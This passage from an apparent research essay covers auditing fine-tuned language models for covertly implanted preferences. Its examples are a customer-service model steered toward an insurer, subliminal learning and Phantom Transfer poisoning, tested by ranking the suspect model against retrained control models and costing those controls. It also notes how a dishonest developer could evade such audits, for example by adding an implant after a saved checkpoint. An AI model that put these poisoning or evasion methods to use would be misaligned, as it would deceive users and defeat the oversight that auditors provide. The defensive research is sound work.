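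A higher count does not show that anyone planted the preference. In the original example, honest customer-service data raised the count from 30 to 75, and data from a retailer with good experience of one insurer might raise it further. Any search over many names has the same problem, since ordinary data changes the counts for hundreds of them. Lamerton and Roger's diluted models had about six times the KL divergence from the starting checkpoint that the undiluted ones had, presumably because the added chat also changed the model.

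The auditor can narrow the search by comparing each company's average rise in recommendations with how often the declared files mention it. A large rise for a company with hundreds of favourable mentions has an obvious explanation in those mentions, which the auditor can read and judge. If the files never mention an insurer that gains 80 recommendations, subliminal learning becomes a serious possibility.

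*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) shows that such traits can be identified without the training data, using only the student's weight change and word directions computed from the starting model. The paper also points out a weakness in the animal experiments. The teacher both likes owls and tends to talk about them, so the student may have learned the concept and not the preference.

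Such a search may rank related names alongside or above the planted one. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that training on one teacher's numbers can also raise related traits, for example within clusters of similar colours. In *Phantom Transfer*, a GPT-4.1 student trained towards Stalin named him in 16% of answers, and him or a similar figure in 47%. An unexplained rise in preference for three insurers could therefore come from an implant for only one of them.

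Preferences also shift by accident, without anything in the files to explain the change. In the experiment with Qwen and OLMo, Qwen was trained on numbers from an OLMo teacher that was biased towards tigers. The share of Qwen's answers that named the tiger then fell from 8.4% to 2.6%, a large shift against the teacher's bias.

### Retraining on a different base model

If the preference transfers only between models that share a starting checkpoint, the declared data should have little effect on an unrelated model. The auditor could fine-tune a Llama or Qwen model on the retailer's files and see whether the insurer's count rises there too. If it rises in the controls but not in the unrelated model, the data probably works only in combination with the declared checkpoint, as it would in subliminal learning from number sequences. If the conversations give honest reasons to recommend the insurer,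 the count should rise in any competent model.

This comparison is useful against only one kind of hidden data. Draganov and colleagues also trained three more students, from other model families, on 20,000 examples each. The planted preference for Reagan appeared in 6%, 74% and 96% of their answers, and the one for Catholicism in 38%, 40% and 12%. Students trained on the clean data scored zero. So if the insurer's count rises in every family, an auditor can't conclude that the reason is visible in the text.

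A missing effect is also hard to interpret. Tang and colleagues found that some models pass on a preference well but acquire one poorly, so the auditor should try several base models. Each needs its own reference model trained on neutral data, because the base models start with different preferences and any fine-tuning shifts them.

### Removing the suspicious sources

Controls that omit one declared source help the auditor judge whether forgotten data could explain a high score, and they also help identify which declared source carries the preference. If the insurer's average falls from 155 to 75 when the contractor's answers are left out, those answers carry the effect.

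The auditor has to drop the whole source, not only the flagged examples, because the filtering experiments in *Phantom Transfer* showed that the unflagged ones carry the preference too. That requires the kind of provenance records that *AI Integrity* recommends. If one contractor wrote the answers in all the files, there is no clean source. If two sources both carry the preference, removing one may barely lower the count.

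A fall in the count is also not evidence of motive, because removing honest reviews that praise the insurer's quick payments would lower it just as much.

### Independent data of the same kind

The auditor could instead commission new data from another firm, which would collect customer-service questions and write answers without access to the contractor's files. Controls trained on this data would lack a preference planted in the original answers, openly or subliminally, so the suspect should stand out.

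Here the number of data sets matters more than the number of training runs. Suppose innocent firms produce data sets whose average counts vary with a standard deviation of 20, on top of the 27 between seeds. If the auditor trains 19 controls on one new data set, they all share its quirks, and an innocent suspect would outscore all of them about 12% of the time instead of 5%. For a valid test, each control needs its own independently produced data set, which is rarely affordable when people write the answers.

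An honest developer can also fail the test because the new data lacks something particular to the retailer. If customers really did have good experiences with the insurer, the retailer's conversations will show this and the commissioned ones won't. The two groups can also differ on other measurements. In *Phantom Transfer*, GPT-4.1 Mini scored 56% on a general knowledge test after training on the clean Gemma answers, but between 23% and 36% after training on the poisoned ones. A broad statistic would detect that gap without showing whether the model has a preference.

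The best case is machine-written data. If the contractor declares that a named model wrote the answers from a given set of questions and a given instruction, the auditor can regenerate the answers with fresh random choices for every control. The controls would then lack the influence of any private instruction that the contractor left out. Draganov and colleagues in effect did this for their comparison runs, using the same teacher, questions and request for short answers, and got 2% or less, against 51% for the Gemma teacher. The questions need checking too, because Draganov and colleagues also planted a conditional preference partly through the questions' wording.

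The table gives the most likely result of each check for four reasons why the retailer's declared data might favour the insurer.

| Check | Honest good experience | Openly planted conversations | Number-style subliminal data | Phantom Transfer data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controls against the starting checkpoint | Count rises | Count rises | Count rises | Count rises |
| A different base model | Count rises | Count rises | Little or no rise | Count usually rises |
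| Removing the source responsible | Count falls | Count falls | Count falls | Count falls |
| Independent data | Suspect stands out | Suspect stands out | Suspect stands out | Suspect stands out |
| Reading the files | Finds good reasons | Finds steering | Finds nothing | Finds nothing |

No retraining experiment can distinguish the first two columns, so someone has to read the conversations and decide whether the reasons for recommending the insurer are true. Reading alone doesn't help with the last two columns, but if an insurer's count rises and the conversations show no reason for it, that is evidence of hidden data.

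### What the controls isolate

The suspect's total change from the starting checkpoint splits into two parts:

suspect − checkpoint = (controls' average − checkpoint) + (suspect − controls' average).

In this section's example, 130 = 125 + 5. For the suspect that scored 164 against the original controls, 134 = 45 + 89. The two suspects behave almost identically towards customers, but in the first case nearly all of the preference came from the declared recipe, and in the second most of it did not. The rank test examines only the last term, so it isolates a preference that entered outside the declared recipe. (A preference already present in the starting checkpoint appears in neither term.)

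Whether the test can detect a preference carried by the declared data depends on where the recipe begins. If it begins with finished files, every control inherits the effects of any private instruction given to the model that wrote them. If the developer must also declare how the files were made, and the auditor can repeat that step, the controls are trained on files made without the private instruction, and the test can detect its effects. An auditor who can't repeat the step should report a high p-value only as a finding that the declared files and settings are enough to produce the model's treatment of the insurer.

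## How many controls are needed and what they cost

The number of controls an audit needs depends on how often the auditor is willing to accuse an innocent developer. If no control scores as high as the suspect, the rank formula gives its smallest possible p-value, 1/(N + 1). To reject at a threshold α, the auditor therefore needs at least

N = 1/α − 1

controls, which is 19 for a threshold of 5%, 99 for 1% and 999 for 0.1%. With the largest-score correction, these numbers are the same for one name or 500.

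The next table shows how often each test detects an implant that affects one known name, assuming scores follow a bell curve. Separation is the implant's effect in standard deviations of the control models' scores.

| Threshold | Controls | Catches a separation of 3 | Catches a separation of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 85% | Over 99% |
| 1% | 99 | 68% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 41% | 95% |

A stricter threshold takes more training and misses more implants. Adding controls at the same threshold helps only a little. At a 5% threshold, an unlimited number would raise the share of implants detected from 85% to 91%.

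Whether 5% is strict enough depends on why the auditor is testing. In the earlier example of 10,000 routine audits, 100 models had an implanted preference, and a 5% threshold led to about 495 false accusations. A 0.1% threshold would lead to about 10, and even if it caught only 41 of the 100 implants, about four in five accusations would be correct. An auditor with a credible tip about one insurer can reasonably use 19 controls, but routine screening needs far more.

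### Stopping at the first control that beats the suspect

An auditor can usually avoid training the full set. In a test with 19 controls and a 5% threshold, the test cannot flag the suspect once a single control matches or beats it, because p can then be no lower than 2/20. The auditor can train the controls one at a time and stop at the first such control. The decision is the same as with all 19, so the false alarm rate is still 5%.

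An innocent suspect still leads after i controls with probability 1/(i + 1), so the auditor trains on average

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N

controls for it. That is 3.5 controls when N is 19, 5.2 when N is 99 and only 7.5 when N is 999. Half of all innocent suspects need just one. The auditor pays for the full set only when the suspect keeps winning, and that is when the money is best spent.

This shortcut doesn't weaken the test's premises, but it takes longer than training the controls in parallel and leaves few scores to publish. It also requires a score that doesn't depend on the other models, so it doesn't work for the search over 500 names, which standardises each model against all the others.

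### Assuming that scores follow a bell curve

An auditor who can afford only a few controls can assume that their scores follow a normal distribution, the bell curve. Let m be the average score of n controls and s their standard deviation. The auditor rejects if the suspect's score is above

m + t · s · √(1 + 1/n),

where t is a cut-off from Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. The term 1/n allows for the error in m, and the t distribution allows for the error in s. The table gives t√(1 + 1/n), the number of measured standard deviations by which the suspect must exceed the average.

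| Controls | 5% | 1% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.4 | 8.0 | 26 |
| 5 | 2.3 | 4.1 | 7.9 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| 20 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 3.7 |
| Unlimited | 1.6 | 2.3 | 3.1 |

The corrections matter most when there are few controls. An auditor who trained five controls but used the cut-offs in the last row would accuse 10% of innocent developers with the cut-off meant to accuse 5%, and 2.4% with the one meant to accuse 0.1%.

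At the 5% threshold, a bell curve fitted to ten controls detects an implant with a separation of 3 about 84% of the time, nearly as often as the rank test does with 19. The rate falls to 73% with five controls and 53% with three. The bell curve therefore roughly halves the number of runs needed at 5%. At 0.1% it appears to save far more, using 20 controls instead of 999, but it then detects the same implant only about 30% of the time.

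A threshold of 0.1% depends on the far tail of the distribution, which 20 scores can't show. For the suspect that scored 164 against the 19 invented controls, the rank test gives p = 0.05 and the bell curve gives about 0.002. But the controls' scores are lopsided, with the lowest 32 below the median and the highest 69 above it. If the auditor first converts each share of chats, q, to log(q / (1 − q)), the scores become nearly symmetrical and the bell curve's p rises to about 0.013. Both bell-curve calculations use the same 20 models, and the data don't show which scale is right.

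Heavier tails make the error worse. Suppose the scores follow a t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which is bell-shaped but produces more extreme values than a normal distribution. With the average and standard deviation known exactly, the 5% cut-off gives false alarms in 3.3% of audits, which is harmless. The 0.1% cut-off gives them in 0.64%, over six times the intended rate.

The bell curve can mislead even more when models fall into separate groups. In an earlier example, one training run in ten produced a model that recommended the insurer in about 300 chats instead of about 75. Five controls all come from the main group 59% of the time. An innocent suspect then has a 10% chance of coming from the other group, which lies far beyond even the 0.1% cut-off, so the real false alarm rate is about 6%. With 20 controls, it is still about 1.2%. The bell curve is defensible for a 5%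 test with around ten controls, but an auditor should not use it to claim a one-in-a-thousand result.

### How many reference models privacy researchers use

Privacy researchers have the most experience with this kind of calculation. In membership inference, an attacker tries to find out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. The attacker trains shadow models, also called reference models, to learn how a model treats the record depending on whether it was trained on that record.

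The best-known method, the Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA), dates from 2022. It trains some shadow models with the record and some without it, fits a bell curve to each group's scores, and calculates which curve fits the target model's score better. *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (2026) describes an "offline" version that takes less compute because it trains only the models without the record. These models correspond to the controls in an audit, which are trained without the implant.

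The original experiments used 256 shadow models for most datasets, though the attack's success rate rose little beyond 64. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested whether similar numbers suffice for language models by pretraining more than 4,000 of them, with 10 million to one billion parameters each. For a 140-million-parameter target, going from one reference model to eight raised the AUROC by 13.3%, and going to 64 raised it by another 7.6%. Doubling from 128 to 256 added only 0.2%, so they used 128 for the rest of the study. Even then, the AUROC stayed below 0.7.

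These numbers are much larger than 19 because the attackers' task is harder. They test many records and want very few false alarms, often one in a thousand or fewer, and a single record has only a tiny effect on a large model. An auditor tests one suspect for a preference that a few hundred conversations may have taught it. The auditor's threshold determines the number of controls, so an audit doesn't necessarily need the 128 that LiRA uses.

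Using many reference models also does not guarantee the stated error rate. Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, trained 256 shadow models for image classifiers and for a model of shopping records. They set the attack's threshold from the shadow models alone, as a real attacker would have to. The false positive rates missed their targets, and the records flagged at very low false positive rates changed considerably between training runs. Rankings of records by vulnerability were more stable. These results are a further reason to distrust the far tail of a bell curve, although none of the models was a language model.

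With fewer than about 64 models, LiRA works better if the attacker estimates one spread for all records instead of a separate spread for each. An auditor could likewise pool the spread of many company names across the controls. With three controls and a well-measured pooled spread, the cut-off for a 0.1% false alarm rate falls from 26 standard deviations to 3.6. The auditor must then assume that every name varies equally between seeds. If the insurer's true spread were twice the pooled one, the false alarm rate would be about 6% instead of 0.1%.

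A newer attack called RMIA takes this further by dividing a record's score by the reference models' average, then checking whether that ratio is unusual among thousands of other records. Hayes and colleagues found that it beat LiRA with 4 to 16 reference models but did worse with more than 16. With four, RMIA's AUROC was 0.643 and LiRA's was 0.594. In an audit, other insurers would serve as the other records. This would fail for the same reason as pooling if the insurer under investigation varied more than the rest.

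Other researchers avoid shadow models. *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) states that reliable estimates typically require dozens of them and calls retraining the primary obstacle to routine, large-scale privacy auditing. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) uses the starting checkpoint as its only reference, so each text needs one pass through the target and one through the checkpoint. This comparison isolates what fine-tuning changed, which is enough for a membership attacker but not for an auditor looking for an implanted preference.

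Petrowitsch and colleagues describe supervised detectors that classify a model as clean or backdoored from its weights, but these need a large population of labelled models to train on. Whoever builds the backdoored half of that population has to guess what an attacker would do, which isn't necessary when training controls. If a suitable detector already exists, an auditor could use its output as the test statistic and rank the suspect's score among the controls' scores.

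### The cost of an audit

If T is the cost of one training run and M the cost of measuring one model, an audit with N controls costs

N × r × T + (N + 1) × M.

Here r is the number of training runs per control. It is 1 unless the developer picked the best of several runs, in which case the auditor may have to do the same. If a third of runs fail the developer's quality check, the auditor needs about 29 runs to get 19 usable controls.

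The cheapest control is a low-rank adapter on an open model. If the retailer's 40,000 conversations average 500 tokens and the recipe makes one pass over them, training uses 20 million tokens. Tinker, a service from the company Thinking Machines, trains adapters and charges by the token. *Tinker Model Pricing* (Huynh, 2026) lists a price of $0.44 per million training tokens for the eight-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B, in effect since July 2026. The prices for the larger models come from a copy of Tinker's January price list on skills.sh and may have risen since.

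| Model | One control | 19 controls | 99 controls | 999 controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | $9 | $167 | $871 | $8,791 |
| Qwen3-32B | $29 | $559 | $2,911 | $29,371 |
| Qwen3-235B | $41 | $775 | $4,039 | $40,759 |

The largest model costs only a little more than the middle one because it is a mixture of experts, which uses part of its weights for each token. If the contractor trained the suspect with other software, the auditor should use that software too, and the table is only a guide to the price. Huynh estimates that, for small models, Tinker costs two to four times as much as raw computing power.

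Measurement can cost more than training. At the January prices, 1,000 test chats with Qwen3-8B, each with 500 tokens of prompt and 300 of answer, cost about $0.20. But at an assumed $1 per investigation, having an AI agent investigate each of the 20 models 50 times would cost $1,000, six times as much as training the controls.

For a full fine-tune, Dodd, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models*, give a useful rule. Training takes about

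6 × parameters × tokens

arithmetic operations, and they assume that an Nvidia A100 processor achieves 40% of its peak of 312 trillion operations per second. The retailer's data would then take 2.1 hours on one processor for an eight-billion-parameter model and about 19 hours for one with 70 billion parameters. Nineteen controls would take 41 and 355 processor-hours. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, that is about $80 and $710. The estimate for the larger model is probably low, because splitting a model between processors adds overhead.

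Fine-tuning small models takes very little compute. Altaf ran every full fine-tune of the half-billion-parameter Qwen model on a single processor with 6 GB of memory, as many laptops have. By the same rule, each run would take about two minutes on an A100. Pretraining takes more compute because it uses far more text. Dodd and colleagues estimate that training 127 one-billion-parameter reference models takes 932 A100-hours in total, or about seven hours per model. For a family of models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, they said LiRA required too much compute and used RMIA with four references instead.

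No frontier developer appears to have published the cost of a post-training run with reinforcement learning. That cost includes generating the model's answers, grading them, running the programs in which the model acts, and the training itself. If Qwen3-235B, an open model, wrote one million answers of 5,000 tokens each and was trained on all of them, the run would cost $18,700 at Tinker's January prices, excluding the grader and the programs. At that price, 19 controls would cost about $355,000 and 99 about $1.9 million. A frontier run is presumably much larger.

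If post-training takes 5% of a model's total compute, 19 controls take 95% as much compute as the developer spent on the whole model. Time may be a tighter limit than money. If a run occupies a cluster for three weeks, 19 runs occupy it for more than a year. Three controls would take nine weeks, but assuming scores follow a bell curve, the suspect would have to score 3.4 standard deviations above the controls' average to be rejected at the 5% level.

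### Cheaper controls and the premises they weaken

The most defensible way to cut costs is to repeat only the last stage of training, starting from the checkpoint before it. Chang and colleagues found that models post-trained from the same checkpoint agree far more closely than models from different pretraining runs. The gap was about the same size when they replaced the post-training safety data with other public safety data. Repeating the earlier stages would therefore add variation that the suspect's last stage never had, and it would cost more. Chang and colleagues stopped before reinforcement learning, so their figures may not hold for a final stage that uses it.

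The auditor must then assume that the earlier stages are clean, because a preference planted before the last stage sits in the checkpoint that every control inherits. Testing each stage separately removes this assumption but requires more training. With three stages, a combined false alarm rate of 5% requires a threshold of 1.67% for each stage, which takes 59 controls per stage, or 177 stage-runs in total. Nineteen controls that repeat all three stages in sequence take only 57 stage-runs, but the separate tests also locate the stage where something went wrong.

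Shortening the control runs weakens the assumption that the suspect is one more draw from the same recipe. A control that stops after a quarter of the steps has usually changed less than the suspect, and side effects can appear late, as Schreiber and Goldstein saw with emergent misalignment. The one valid way to shorten the runs is to train the controls to a step at which the developer saved the suspect, using the full run's learning-rate schedule, and compare them with that checkpoint. This test is exact but can't detect anything that entered training after the checkpoint, so a dishonest developer who knew about the plan would add the implant later.

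The baseline assumes that the controls start from the same checkpoint as the suspect, and controls built from a smaller model do not. Scores also may not change smoothly with model size. Hayes and colleagues matched the amount of training text to the size of each model and expected their attack to work about equally well on all of them, but its AUROC was 0.699 at 85 million parameters, 0.547 at 489 million and 0.654 at 604 million. Small models are still useful for trial runs, such as checking that the training code works or ruling out a test statistic that clearly fails, but the auditor should not rank the suspect's score among theirs.

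Reusing controls across audits is safe when the suspects have the same recipe. Ten innocent suspects that share 19 controls produce at least one false alarm 34% of the time, compared with 40% if each has its own 19 controls. The expected number of false alarms is 0.5 either way, but shared controls tend to produce them in clusters, because an unusually low-scoring set would make several developers look guilty at once.

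An auditor might also keep a bank of controls from many customer-service recipes and reuse them. This assumes that the training data doesn't affect the score, which is false if one retailer's customers had good experiences with an insurer and another's did not. The auditor could more plausibly use the bank to estimate the spread of scores and train a few new controls to estimate the average, but the spread also varies between recipes. Developers can also train against a bank more easily if they have seen it.

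The developer's discarded runs are another source of controls. If the developer trained ten models and kept them all, the nine unreleased ones cost the auditor nothing. But whoever planted a preference in the released model may have planted it in the other nine too, and the released model may have been chosen by a rule that favours that preference. The discarded models are better used to check the developer's account of how many runs there were than to replace controls the auditor trained.

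### Who can run the controls

For the retailer, access to the data is a bigger obstacle than money. An independent auditor could train 19 adapters for a few hundred dollars, but needs the conversations, the training code and the right checkpoint. The retailer can require the contractor to hand these over in their contract. It can't require the same for the earlier training of the open base model, whose developer may have released the weights without the data.

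For a frontier model, usually only the developer has the data, code, graders and processors needed to train the controls. The developer could train them itself, but an insider who tampered with the suspect model might also be able to tamper with the controls. The team that trains the controls should therefore be separate from the team that trained the suspect model, and should start from records that neither team can alter.

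Outside evaluators could retrain control models if a company let them start training runs on its own cluster. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding third-party evaluators in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI. Evaluators who may only question models or read documents can't train the controls needed for a null distribution. They would need a compute budget, permission to copy the recipe into new runs, and access to data that the company may be unable to share even internally. A government institute would need the same access, plus its own cluster or time on the company's.

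Forethought suggests that companies could give defenders two advantages, more compute than the attacker and the last move. Retrained controls use both, because the auditor does 19 training runs to the attacker's one and can choose the statistic after the suspect's weights are final. But the auditor can't repeat the declared recipe without a record of the training data. Forethought thinks AI companies will more likely than not keep tamper-proof records of all training data by the time secret loyalties could be catastrophic, because capable AI systems would by then speed up the engineering. Forethought expects companies to be less prepared if superhuman AI arrives within a few years.
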